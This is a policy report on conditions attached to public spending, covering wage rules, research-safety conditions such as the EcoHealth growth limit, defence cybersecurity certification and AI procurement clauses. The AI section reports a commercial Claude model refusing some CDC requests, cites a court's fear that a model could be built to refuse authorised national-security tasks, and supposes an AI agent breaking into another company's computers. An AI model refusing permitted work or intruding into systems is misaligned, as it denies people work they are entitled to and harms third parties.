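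There is little direct evidence of how well developers comply. Large projects take years to build, and the IRS generally has three years after a return to examine it, so many of the relevant audits could not have finished by late 2026. The number of companies claiming the full credit would show only how many say they complied. Research on general minimum wages provides indirect evidence. Round cites a comparison in which violations were 61% less likely in states with the strongest enforcement than in states with none. Those states may differ in other ways, and none offered employers a $24 million reward for complying, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that a large reward can replace inspections.

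The budget law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025 cut short the credits for wind and solar power. New projects had to begin construction within a year or start operating by the end of 2027. Credits for technologies such as nuclear power and batteries last into the 2030s. The law kept the wage and apprenticeship conditions on the credits, but they apply to fewer projects because fewer qualify.

### Labour terms in the CHIPS awards

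The CHIPS and Science Act, also of August 2022, provided $39 billion in support for semiconductor factories and required Davis-Bacon wages on their construction. The Commerce Department added its own terms when it invited applications in 2023. Companies seeking more than $150 million had to submit a childcare plan for factory and construction workers. The department also encouraged project labour agreements, in which unions and contractors settle pay and conditions for a whole site before hiring begins. It then negotiated detailed terms with each company. The Act's 25% tax credit for chip factories had no wage condition.

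After January 2025 the new administration reopened some of the awards. Intel had signed an agreement for up to $7.86 billion in November 2024. In August 2025 the government converted the unpaid part of its support into shares, taking a stake of about 10%, and the amended agreement dropped earlier project milestones and profit-sharing terms. The fate of the childcare and training promises across the programme is less clear. The department and a company could change those by agreement too, but not the Davis-Bacon requirement for a grant-funded factory, because Congress had put it in the statute. The 2025 budget law raised the tax credit for chip factories to 35%, still with no wage condition.

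### How long each kind of condition lasts

| Form | Who can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president alone | The $15 contractor minimum, revoked after less than four years |
| Regulation under an order | The agencies, or Congress by simple majority | The 2016 disclosure rules, blocked before they took effect and then repealed |
| Statute | Congress | The clean-energy wage conditions, still in force for a shrinking set of projects |
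| Signed award | The two parties | Intel's milestones, dropped after nine months |

An executive order can last a long time if successive presidents want to keep it, as Johnson's did. A statute is harder to remove, but a wage condition attached to a subsidy cannot outlast the subsidy. Industries that lobby for the subsidy may not care whether the wage rules come with it.

Signing a contract does not guarantee that its wage terms will be enforced. A company can hold the government to promises that benefit the company, such as payment, but it is unlikely to object if the government stops insisting on terms that benefit its workers. When Trump revoked Biden's minimum-wage order, the contracts signed under it still contained the wage clause, but the Labor Department announced that it would no longer enforce the order. Workers would be more likely to keep such a term if they could enforce it themselves,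 as employees can under Sebastopol's living-wage ordinance and Germany's new law.

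## Safety rules attached to research grants and defence contracts

In 1966 the US Public Health Service announced that it would fund research on human beings only if a committee at the researcher's institution had reviewed the risks and the consent arrangements. Congress wrote this requirement into law in 1974, two years after newspapers revealed that the same agency had left hundreds of black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis to study the disease. Agencies have since made safety practices a condition of grants for genetic engineering and virus research, and of defence contracts that involve sensitive data.

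Safety practices are harder to check than wages, because no schedule lists how much risk a volunteer may run or how carefully a technician must handle a virus. Agencies have mostly dealt with this by prescribing procedures, such as who must approve the work and when to report a problem, but an institution can follow the procedures and still do something dangerous.

### Ethics boards and the suspension at Johns Hopkins

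An institution that wants federal money for research on people gives the government a written assurance that it will follow the rules. It must use a review board of at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. The board can reject a study, demand changes or stop it later. It reviews a study before anyone is exposed to harm, whereas a wage investigator usually arrives after an employer has underpaid its workers.

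But the board relies on what researchers tell it and seldom watches an experiment. Many of its members work for the institution that will receive the grant, so they have some of the same conflict of interest as a purchasing office that checks its own contractors.

The system failed at Johns Hopkins University in 2001. Researchers studying how healthy lungs keep their airways open asked volunteers to inhale hexamethonium, a drug that regulators had not approved for inhalation. The first volunteer developed a cough and shortness of breath, but the lead researcher continued the study without promptly telling the review board. The third volunteer, Ellen Roche, was a healthy 24-year-old who worked at the university's asthma centre. She fell ill soon after inhaling the drug and died on 2 June.

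On 19 July the federal Office for Human Research Protections suspended nearly all the university's federally funded research on people, more than 2,000 studies. Researchers could continue only where stopping would harm the participants. The office found that the researchers and the board had both missed reports from the 1950s linking the drug to lung damage. It also found that the board had not discussed most new studies individually at its meetings, although the rules required it to.

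The office let research resume in stages within a week, after Hopkins submitted a plan to correct these faults. Studies that lacked a proper review at a full meeting needed one before they could restart. The university also set up more boards to spread the work.

Hopkins called the suspension unwarranted. It does look excessive as a punishment for one study, but it is easier to defend as a response to the board's habits, which affected every study it had approved. But the government could hardly have continued the suspension for long, because Hopkins received more federal money for medical research than any other university and many of its patients were in trials.

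It is hard to establish whether the changes made volunteers safer, because deaths like Roche's are rare. A university that enrolled 5,000 volunteers a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying because of a study, would have about a 22% chance of going three years without a death even if it changed nothing.

### The recombinant DNA guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Scientists had called for a pause in some of this work two years earlier. The guidelines matched containment to the estimated risk of each type of experiment. The current version requires each institution to have a biosafety committee with at least two outside members.

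An institution that receives any NIH support for recombinant research must follow the agency's guidelines in all such research, including work that a private company pays for. This prevents a professor from avoiding the guidelines by moving a risky experiment to a privately funded lab. Britain's 1946 resolution used similarly wide coverage to deal with contractors' double pay scales. If an institution breaks the guidelines, NIH can cut off money for the project involved or for all the institution's recombinant research. It can also require its approval before future projects begin.

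A company that takes no NIH money can ignore the guidelines unless another law applies them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed such a law in 1977, making the guidelines binding on everyone in the city. It thus used rules already written as a funding condition for ordinary regulation.

Researchers could also take the work abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA to two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the approval of his university's committees. He lost some of his federal grants. The sanction worked because Cline still wanted American money, but it came after he had treated the patients.

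The guidelines rely heavily on institutions to report their own accidents. Under the present deadlines, listed in a table of proposed changes (NIH, 2026), institutions have 30 days to report significant problems, but must immediately report an overt exposure in a laboratory at biosafety level 2, or even a potential exposure at the two highest levels, 3 and 4. As with complaints about wages, a higher number of reported accidents may only mean better reporting.

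NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invites comments until 19 October on a draft policy to replace the guidelines. The draft would cover all biohazards, including unmodified natural pathogens, and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. A senior official at each institution would have to submit an assurance for NIH's approval every four years. This would add a check before grant money is paid, but it would mainly examine the institution's written policies.

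### A limit on virus growth

NIH tried a more precise condition on a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied how diseases pass from animals to people. The grant began in 2014 and paid for research on bat coronaviruses, some of it done by a subrecipient, the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for certain gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more dangerous or transmissible.

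The Department of Health and Human Services' *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), which explains why the department debarred EcoHealth, traces the growth limit to a letter of May 2016. NIH asked whether the planned work fell under the pause. EcoHealth replied that its hybrid viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous, but offered to stop and report if any of them grew much faster than expected. NIH agreed that the pause did not apply and wrote a version of the offer into the grant. If a hybrid virus grew more than ten times (one log) better than its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send NIH the data.

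The term set a numerical limit, which made it much closer to a wage rate than to a promise to work safely. If the parent strain produced a million virus particles in a sample, a hybrid that produced more than ten million would cross the limit. But the term did not specify how long after infection, or in which tissue, to measure the virus.

NIH also failed to keep the term consistent. It left the term out of the 2017 award notice by mistake. The 2018 notice restored a weaker version, which required EcoHealth to notify NIH immediately but no longer to stop automatically. It also changed the comparison from the parent strain to "wild type strains".

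The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) found that NIH never clearly defined how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should give "immediate" notice. Reporting an unexpected result could trigger further review and delay the research, so those required to report had a reason to read "immediate" narrowly.

### Late reports and missing notebooks

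EcoHealth's progress report for the grant's fifth year was due by the end of September 2019 but did not arrive until 3 August 2021. NIH's rules required staff to follow up on a late report within 30 days, but the auditors found no sign that anyone had done so until July 2021.

When NIH finally read the report, it concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had probably exceeded the growth limit. EcoHealth disputed this and also argued that the figures came from an experiment it had already described in its April 2018 report. NIH's experts thought these were more likely two different experiments. The auditors agreed with NIH that an annual report did not count as immediate notice either way, but they did not judge the science. NIH told them it did not believe either experiment was associated with the virus that caused COVID-19.

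The original laboratory notebooks could have settled whether there was one experiment or two. NIH asked for them in November 2021 and again in January 2022, but EcoHealth had no copies. It forwarded the requests to Wuhan and received nothing. EcoHealth's agreement with the Wuhan institute had left out a federally required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records. The clause might not have produced the notebooks, since an American agency has little power over a laboratory in China, but without it EcoHealth had no contractual right to demand them.

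The auditors found that the institute had cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years but stopped after the COVID-19 outbreak. A funder that depends on a subrecipient's cooperation can lose access to records when it most needs them. A Davis-Bacon contractor, by contrast, must file its payroll every week, so the government already has a copy when a dispute begins.

Weak monitoring extended beyond this grant. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required* found that NIH lacked about three-quarters of the audit reports that foreign recipients owed it.

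The auditors found it much easier to check EcoHealth's spending than its virus research. They examined 150 transactions, worth $2.58 million, and identified $89,171 in costs that the grants did not allow, such as salaries above the NIH cap. EcoHealth said it had repaid the full amount.

### From termination to debarment

NIH first tried to sanction EcoHealth in April 2020, months before anyone followed up on the missing report. It told EcoHealth to stop paying the Wuhan institute because of allegations about the origin of the pandemic. Five days later it terminated the whole grant "for convenience", which was not a valid ground under the department's regulations, and the letter did not explain how to appeal. NIH withdrew the termination in July and suspended the grant instead. It also awarded EcoHealth two new grants that year, and attached extra monitoring conditions to them in January 2022,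 citing a history of non-compliance.

The later sanctions followed the proper steps but took much longer. NIH ended the Wuhan institute's part of the grant in August 2022, and the department debarred the institute for ten years in September 2023. It suspended EcoHealth in May 2024. On 17 January 2025, more than five years after the missed deadline, it debarred both EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years, as the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) announced.

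EcoHealth had blamed the late report on being locked out of NIH's online system. The agency's logs showed that EcoHealth was not locked out and had used the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021. In January 2025 EcoHealth dismissed Daszak, offered to accept an independent monitor and promised to do no more research on recombinant viruses. The debarring official replied that the changes "came too late" and that she did not believe they were authentic.

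She had some reason for doubt, since EcoHealth made its main concessions only when it was about to lose all its federal funding. The case for leniency is that debarment is meant to protect the government in future, and EcoHealth would have posed less danger than before if it was monitored and no longer did the risky work. Refusing such an offer may also discourage other recipients from reforming late. But if reform just before a decision were always enough, recipients would have little reason to answer the first letter.

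### The 2025 order on biological research

President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of 5 May 2025 made the penalties for this kind of breach explicit. It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and told agencies to suspend such research at home until a new policy was ready. Every federal grant or contract for life-science research was to contain four terms:

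- The recipient agrees that compliance is material to the government's payment decisions, as in the diversity order of January 2025.
- It certifies that it does not take part in or fund prohibited research abroad, even with other money.
- A violation by a researcher may count as a violation by the employer.
- A violator may lose its current funding at once and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

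The third term gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff, much as the main contractor's liability for unpaid wages does in construction. The fourth can impose a penalty far out of proportion to a mistake. If one laboratory with a $500,000 grant breaks the rules, a university with $200 million a year in life-science grants could lose $1 billion over five years. An agency is unlikely to impose that penalty on a major university, so the threat is probably much smaller in practice.

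The order allowed 120 days for a replacement policy, but the White House took more than 14 months. In the meantime NIH relied on two of its own notices from May and June 2025, listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The final text, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026 but had not taken effect by early October. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November as the scheduled date and reports that some infectious-disease experts fear the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks.

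The federal policy on gain-of-function research covers any biological agent, whereas its 2024 predecessor relied mainly on a list. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), research is prohibited if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" certain outcomes that could seriously harm society. Institutions must assess all their life-science projects against this test and monitor some research that the government does not fund. Work that might meet the definition can still receive funding after further review, including by an independent body.

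A list is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a named virus is in the freezer, but it misses dangerous work on anything not listed. The broader test covers that work but leaves more room for disagreement about what counts. The word "achieves" is especially difficult, because an unexpected result could make a permitted experiment a prohibited one. A scientist who gets such a result and fears five years without grants has more reason to conceal it than EcoHealth did. Agencies could reduce the risk of concealment by treating prompt reporting of an unexpected result as compliance.

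### Cybersecurity and the move to outside assessors

Defence contractors hold much sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. Since the end of 2017, most contractors handling it have had to apply 110 security controls from a federal standard, which cover areas such as passwords, access rights and responses to an attack. At first the Defense Department largely relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. From late 2020 contractors also had to assess themselves and submit a score before winning new work. A firm that meets every control scores 110 and loses one, three or five points for each control it lacks, so the lowest possible score is minus 203.

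MORSECORP, a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, submitted a score of 104 in January 2021. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that the correct score was minus 142. MORSECORP left the old score in the government's system until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It had also used an email provider for more than four years without ensuring that it met the required security standards.

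MORSECORP settled in March 2025 for $4.6 million and, unlike IBM and Deloitte in the diversity cases, admitted the main facts. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls it the first such settlement over a contractor's failure to update its score after an outside assessment produced a lower one. The consultant's finding did not by itself protect the government, because the consultant reported to the company. Foley & Lardner (2025) identifies the whistleblower as the company's head of security, who sued in January 2023. He received $851,000.

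The facts MORSECORP admitted include no theft of data, and so no known loss, but the settlement can be compared with what the company might have saved on security. If proper security would have cost $500,000 a year, MORSECORP saved about $2.5 million over the five years, and the settlement was 1.84 times that saving. Akin sanction would deter only a firm that puts its chance of being caught at 54% or more. The company's real saving is not public, and a lower figure would make the settlement a stronger deterrent.

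A university case raised the different problem of which computers to score. In 2024 the Justice Department accused the Georgia Institute of Technology and its research corporation of submitting a cybersecurity score of 98 in December 2020 for a campus-wide system that did not really exist. It also alleged that a laboratory doing cybersecurity research for the Pentagon had no antivirus software until December 2021. Two members of the university's security staff had brought the case.

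Georgia Tech denied wrongdoing and argued that the government had told it the research did not need these protections. It settled in September 2025 for $875,000. The dispute shows why a condition has to specify what it covers. A university has thousands of computers and many open research projects, so a good average score across the campus would be weak evidence about the one laboratory with sensitive data.

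The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Defense Department's attempt to stop relying on contractors' own scores. It has three levels:

| Level | Information the firm handles | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | The firm itself or an accredited private assessor, every three years |
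| 3 | The most sensitive unclassified information | Government assessors, every three years, after a private assessment at level 2 |

The department announced the programme in 2019, simplified it in 2021 and began putting it into contracts on 10 November 2025. The first phase relies mainly on self-assessment. Under the 2025 timetable, new level 2 contracts involving more sensitive information will generally require assessment by private third parties from 10 November 2026, and the programme will reach all applicable contracts two years later. In early October 2026, seven years after the announcement, most of the change from self-certification to third-party assessment had therefore not yet happened.

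Contractors must require subcontractors that handle the information to meet the appropriate level. Assessors enter their results in a government system, so a firm could not withhold a score of minus 142 the way MORSECORP did. A firm that falls slightly short can receive a conditional certificate and has 180 days to correct the remaining faults, which is more proportionate than excluding it or ignoring the problem.

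The contractor still chooses and pays the private assessor, and an assessor known to be strict may lose customers. Accreditation and conflict-of-interest rules reduce this problem but do not remove it. An assessment also covers a firm's security only at the time it is done, and the firm could let that security lapse during the next three years. The firm must affirm its compliance each year between assessments, so the programme still relies partly on self-certification, backed by the threat of a fraud case.

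Smaller firms object to the cost of assessment. The department estimated that a private level 2 assessment would cost a small company roughly $105,000, or $35,000 a year, in addition to the cost of the security measures. A subcontractor that makes $30,000 a year from defence work would do better to give up that work. That may be reasonable if the firm cannot protect the information, but careful firms pay much the same fee as careless ones.

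### Observability, speed and proportion

| Case | Evidence of a breach | Time until the sanction | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | A death, then the board's own records | Seven weeks after the death | Suspension of nearly all federally funded research on people, for less than a week |
| EcoHealth | A late report; notebooks that never left Wuhan | More than four and a half years after the missed deadline | Suspension from all federal awards, then debarment for five years |
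| MORSECORP | A consultant's assessment, exposed by an insider | About four years after the false score | $4.6 million |
| Georgia Tech | Staff who knew how the laboratory worked | Nearly five years after the disputed score | $875,000 |

Security controls are the easiest of these practices to check. Any assessor can test whether a computer has antivirus software and get the same answer. The growth limit was just as precise, but only the people in the laboratory could see whether a virus had exceeded it. Ethics boards have to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and two competent boards may disagree.

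Hopkins was sanctioned fastest, mainly because a death is hard to overlook and the oversight office could act without going to court. NIH also acted fast against EcoHealth in April 2020, but had to back down because it had not followed its own rules. The False Claims Act cases were slow partly because the government had to investigate the allegations and negotiate, and neither settlement could undo the years of weaker data protection.

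A proportionate sanction is difficult to set because the money saved by skipping a precaution can be far less than the harm it risks. Suppose a laboratory saves $20,000 by skipping a test, which creates a one in 10,000 chance of an accident costing $1 billion. The expected harm is $100,000, but a sanction of three times the saving would be only $60,000. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, the sanction would have to be $1 million for the expected penalty to equal the expected harm.

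EcoHealth's grant also barred it from drawing any money for research on human subjects until NIH had confirmed in writing that EcoHealth had met the agency's requirements. NIH added this condition because reviewers had raised concerns about the first-year proposal. The condition gave EcoHealth a reason to produce its documents quickly, and NIH did not have to catch a breach, prove fault or recover money. Withholding money suits risks that a reviewer can identify in advance. It could not have replaced the growth limit, which covered a result that both NIH and EcoHealth had considered unlikely.

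## Conditions on public spending for AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments spend money on artificial intelligence mainly by buying finished systems for their own staff and by helping others develop systems with grants, computing time or land. A condition on a purchase can govern how a model behaves in a government office, but the company has usually trained the model before the contract begins. A condition on development funding could govern how the developer trains the model, tests it and protects it from theft. Between 2023 and 2026 the United States wrote many conditions for purchases and very few for development.

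American policy began with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, in which President Biden told agencies to manage the risks of the AI they used. The order also required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. This requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure industrial supplies for national defence. It was a regulation rather than a condition on spending, because it applied to companies whether or not they took public money. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

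### The budget office's rules for buyers

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, set minimum practices for AI that could affect people's safety or rights. Examples include software that controls machinery or helps decide benefit claims. Agencies had to assess each system's likely effects, test it in realistic conditions, monitor it and train the staff in charge. From December 2024 an agency was supposed to stop using any system that fell short, unless its own chief AI officer granted a waiver.

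A buyer often cannot test an AI system properly without the vendor's help. OMB's memorandum M-24-18 of September 2024 therefore told agencies to require that help in their contracts, including information about training and evaluation, and reports of serious incidents. These terms were due to apply to new tenders from late March 2025, but they had almost no time to take effect because OMB replaced the memorandum on 3 April.

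The replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22, kept much of Biden's approach. Agencies still had to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it and keep a person in charge. On purchasing, OMB now emphasised buying American products and avoiding dependence on one vendor. It also told agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent.

Both administrations based the safety duties on how an agency used a system. A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen would probably not fall under the stricter rules if the agency used it only to draft letters. The rules also relied on each agency to monitor its own compliance, and they did not cover national security systems, so the Pentagon could write its own terms.

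### Neutrality as a condition of payment

In July 2025 Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set conditions on the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy. LLMs are systems trained on huge amounts of text that answer requests in ordinary language. The order's two principles are truth-seeking, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. OMB's guidance of December 2025 told agencies to put these principles into contracts and to declare compliance material to payment. Trump's diversity order had made compliance with anti-discrimination law material to payment in the same way.

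The amount a vendor would owe under the False Claims Act for breaking these terms is hard to predict. Suppose an agency pays $2 million for a chatbot and finds that one answer in 1,000 is politically slanted. Under the reasoning in *Circle C*, the agency received 99.9% of what it paid for, so its loss is $2,000 and triple damages come to $6,000. If a court found that the slant made the whole product worthless, the vendor would owe $6 million. Under *Escobar*, a whistleblower would also have to prove that the slant really mattered to the agency.

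Accuracy can prevent harm, for example when an official asks about the dose of a medicine. Neutrality has little to do with preventing accidents or misuse. It is also hard to check, because two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an answer is neutral.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In its dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted to impose conditions on the government as a vendor. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence,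 but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another vendor. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services.

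The department mainly argued that a supplier should have no veto over what the military may lawfully do. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank allied with Trump, adds that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. This is a serious concern, because a commander cannot renegotiate a usage policy in the middle of an operation. It is a good reason to choose a different vendor, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others, but it is a weaker reason to penalise the company beyond the loss of the contract.

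Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy's restrictions. It relied on the department's word, much as agencies rely on contractors to certify their own compliance.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or spying. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

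The agreement was worth at most $200 million to Anthropic. Hegseth's ban threatened far more revenue, because many large companies that might buy Claude for ordinary office work also have defence contracts.

### Two statutes and two courts

The department designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. The government had justified its actions in a single four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three challenged actions. The memorandum relied on the idea that Anthropic had a back door into models already in use, but by the time of the ruling nobody disputed that it had none.

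The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust a company that had become hostile in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process before acting. She also found that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The government's behaviour also weakened its case. Hegseth had proposed declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a danger, and the department kept negotiating with it afterwards.

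Lin did not require the department to accept Anthropic's restrictions. She noted that everyone agreed it could choose whichever AI vendor it liked.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one. It was considering the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks the department considered authorised and necessary.

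According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority also accepted that less restrictive measures were unavailable and treated the department's failure to follow the Act's advance procedures as harmless error. The different wording of the two statutes explains much of the disagreement between the courts. Their views of the motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the designation was retaliation for criticism, while the appeals court attributed it to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

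The majority's concern has some basis, because companies do train models to refuse certain requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. But a customer can find such refusals by testing a model before relying on it, while deliberate sabotage is much harder to find this way. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so a broad reading of the Act could cover them too.

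Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that it probably would.

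For now, the department can remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. Contractors don't have to act until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. If the appeals court's ruling stands, a vendor that insists on a safety restriction risks being shut out of other companies' defence work as well as losing its own contract.

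### Three versions of a purchasing clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that agencies across the government use to buy goods and services. In March 2026, soon after the Anthropic dispute became public, GSA released a draft clause for AI purchases. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

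The draft also stated that this rule did not require a vendor to retrain its model or alter its weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. A vendor would probably have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked certain requests, but could perhaps have kept refusals trained into the model. Both can stop the same request, so the rule's effect would have depended on how the developer had built its safeguards.

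Another paragraph required contractors to notify the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened a model's safety guardrails. But the clause itself would have forced vendors to remove some guardrails.

GSA published a revised draft in June and issued the final text on 28 September. The table compares the main terms.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
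| Contracts covered | All purchases of AI capabilities | Any contract in which an LLM processes government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Government's licence | Any lawful purpose, with no refusals based on vendor policy | Narrower than in March | A licence to use the LLM |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Ban on foreign components removed | Contractors must maximise use of American systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
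| Other companies in the supply chain | The contractor answers for them | Separate duties for four types of company | Flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data while working on the AI |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Any confirmed or suspected information-security incident | Any incident affecting a company that handles government data | Incidents affecting the LLM that may affect government data |
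| Truth and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | A firm duty to follow both | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |

The June draft was narrower than the March version in most respects. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) points out that it pulled back from the sweeping licence. The draft also required written notice and a chance to correct a breach before the government could end a contract for cause. But it reached further down the supply chain. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the duties had to pass to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, some of which might have no part in the main contract.

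According to Mondaq (2026), the final text narrowed the scope again. It excludes contractors that use an LLM only in their back offices, and products in which the LLM is incidental. It also lets companies with federally authorised cloud systems reuse the incident reports they already file, as long as these contain much the same information and reach the contracting officer at the same time. These concessions are reasonable, since filing the same report again in a different format protects nobody. The clause still overrides vendors' commercial terms, which had been one of the industry's main complaints.

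The final text took effect on 19 October for new GSA tenders, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. MeriTalk reports that formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comment, so the terms may change again.

### Which of these duties concern safety

Most of the final clause protects the government's information and its commercial position. The table sorts the main duties by their purpose.

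| Duty in the final text | Main purpose | Is it a safety practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Provide commercially reasonable means for people to oversee the system, intervene and trace its actions | Letting officials notice and stop a harmful action | Yes |
| Make available a summary of the steps that the system records | Reconstructing what happened | Yes |
| Follow separate rules when a model's safety or performance degrades | Warning the buyer | Yes, as far as safety is concerned |
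| Report security incidents within 72 hours and send daily updates | Protecting government data | Yes, but only for data security |
| Separate government data from other customers' data, restrict where it is kept and delete it at the end | Confidentiality | Yes, but only for data security |
| Do not train models on government data without permission | Confidentiality and ownership | No |
| Let the government export its data and move to another vendor | Competition | No |
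| Prefer American systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments | Protection from foreign influence | Only indirectly |
| Give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model | Continuity of service | Only if the buyer tests the new model |

The duty to report security incidents shows how narrow the safety terms are. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) working for a federal agency broke into another company's computers, but the intrusion could not affect government data, the contractor would not have to report it as a security incident under this clause. The same applies if the model gave a member of the agency's staff detailed help with a weapon. A separate duty requires contractors to report material violations of the clause within 72 hours of having "actual knowledge" of them, so a company that does not look for violations will have few to report.

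The flow-down term may also miss the developer, the company that knows most about the model. It passes duties to subcontractors to the extent that they handle government data, and a developer whose model runs on another company's servers, as Claude did for the Pentagon, may never handle any. The main contractor may also have less power over the developer than it would over a subcontractor in construction, where the main contractor is usually a large firm that can put pressure on smaller ones. With AI, it may be a small reseller that has to accept the terms of a much larger developer.

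The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that contractors may depend on the model's provider to tell them about incidents and system changes, yet remain responsible for meeting the clause's requirements. When checking a subcontractor, a contractor can rely partly on the subcontractor's own attestations. This makes the checks cheaper but brings back the weakness of self-certification that the Defense Department is trying to correct in its cybersecurity programme.

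The March draft would have allowed more direct checks by letting agencies run their own automated tests of a system at any time, including safety tests, and suspend its use until the vendor dealt with any problems. But it covered only the product as government staff used it. The duties that MeriTalk and The Legal 500 describe in the final text also do not require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release or to contain it during training.

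### Land, computing and grants for developers

The clearest American attempt to attach AI safety conditions to public support for AI development was Biden's Executive Order 14141 of 14 January 2025. It directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for very large AI data centres. Companies that won leases would have to pay for construction, supply enough clean electricity and meet high labour standards. They would also have to follow security standards and allow models developed on the sites to be evaluated for national security risks.

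The order put a labour condition and an AI safety condition in the same lease. But the evaluation duty covered only models developed on the leased sites, so a company could have avoided it by training its riskiest model at a private data centre, much as British contractors once kept two pay scales.

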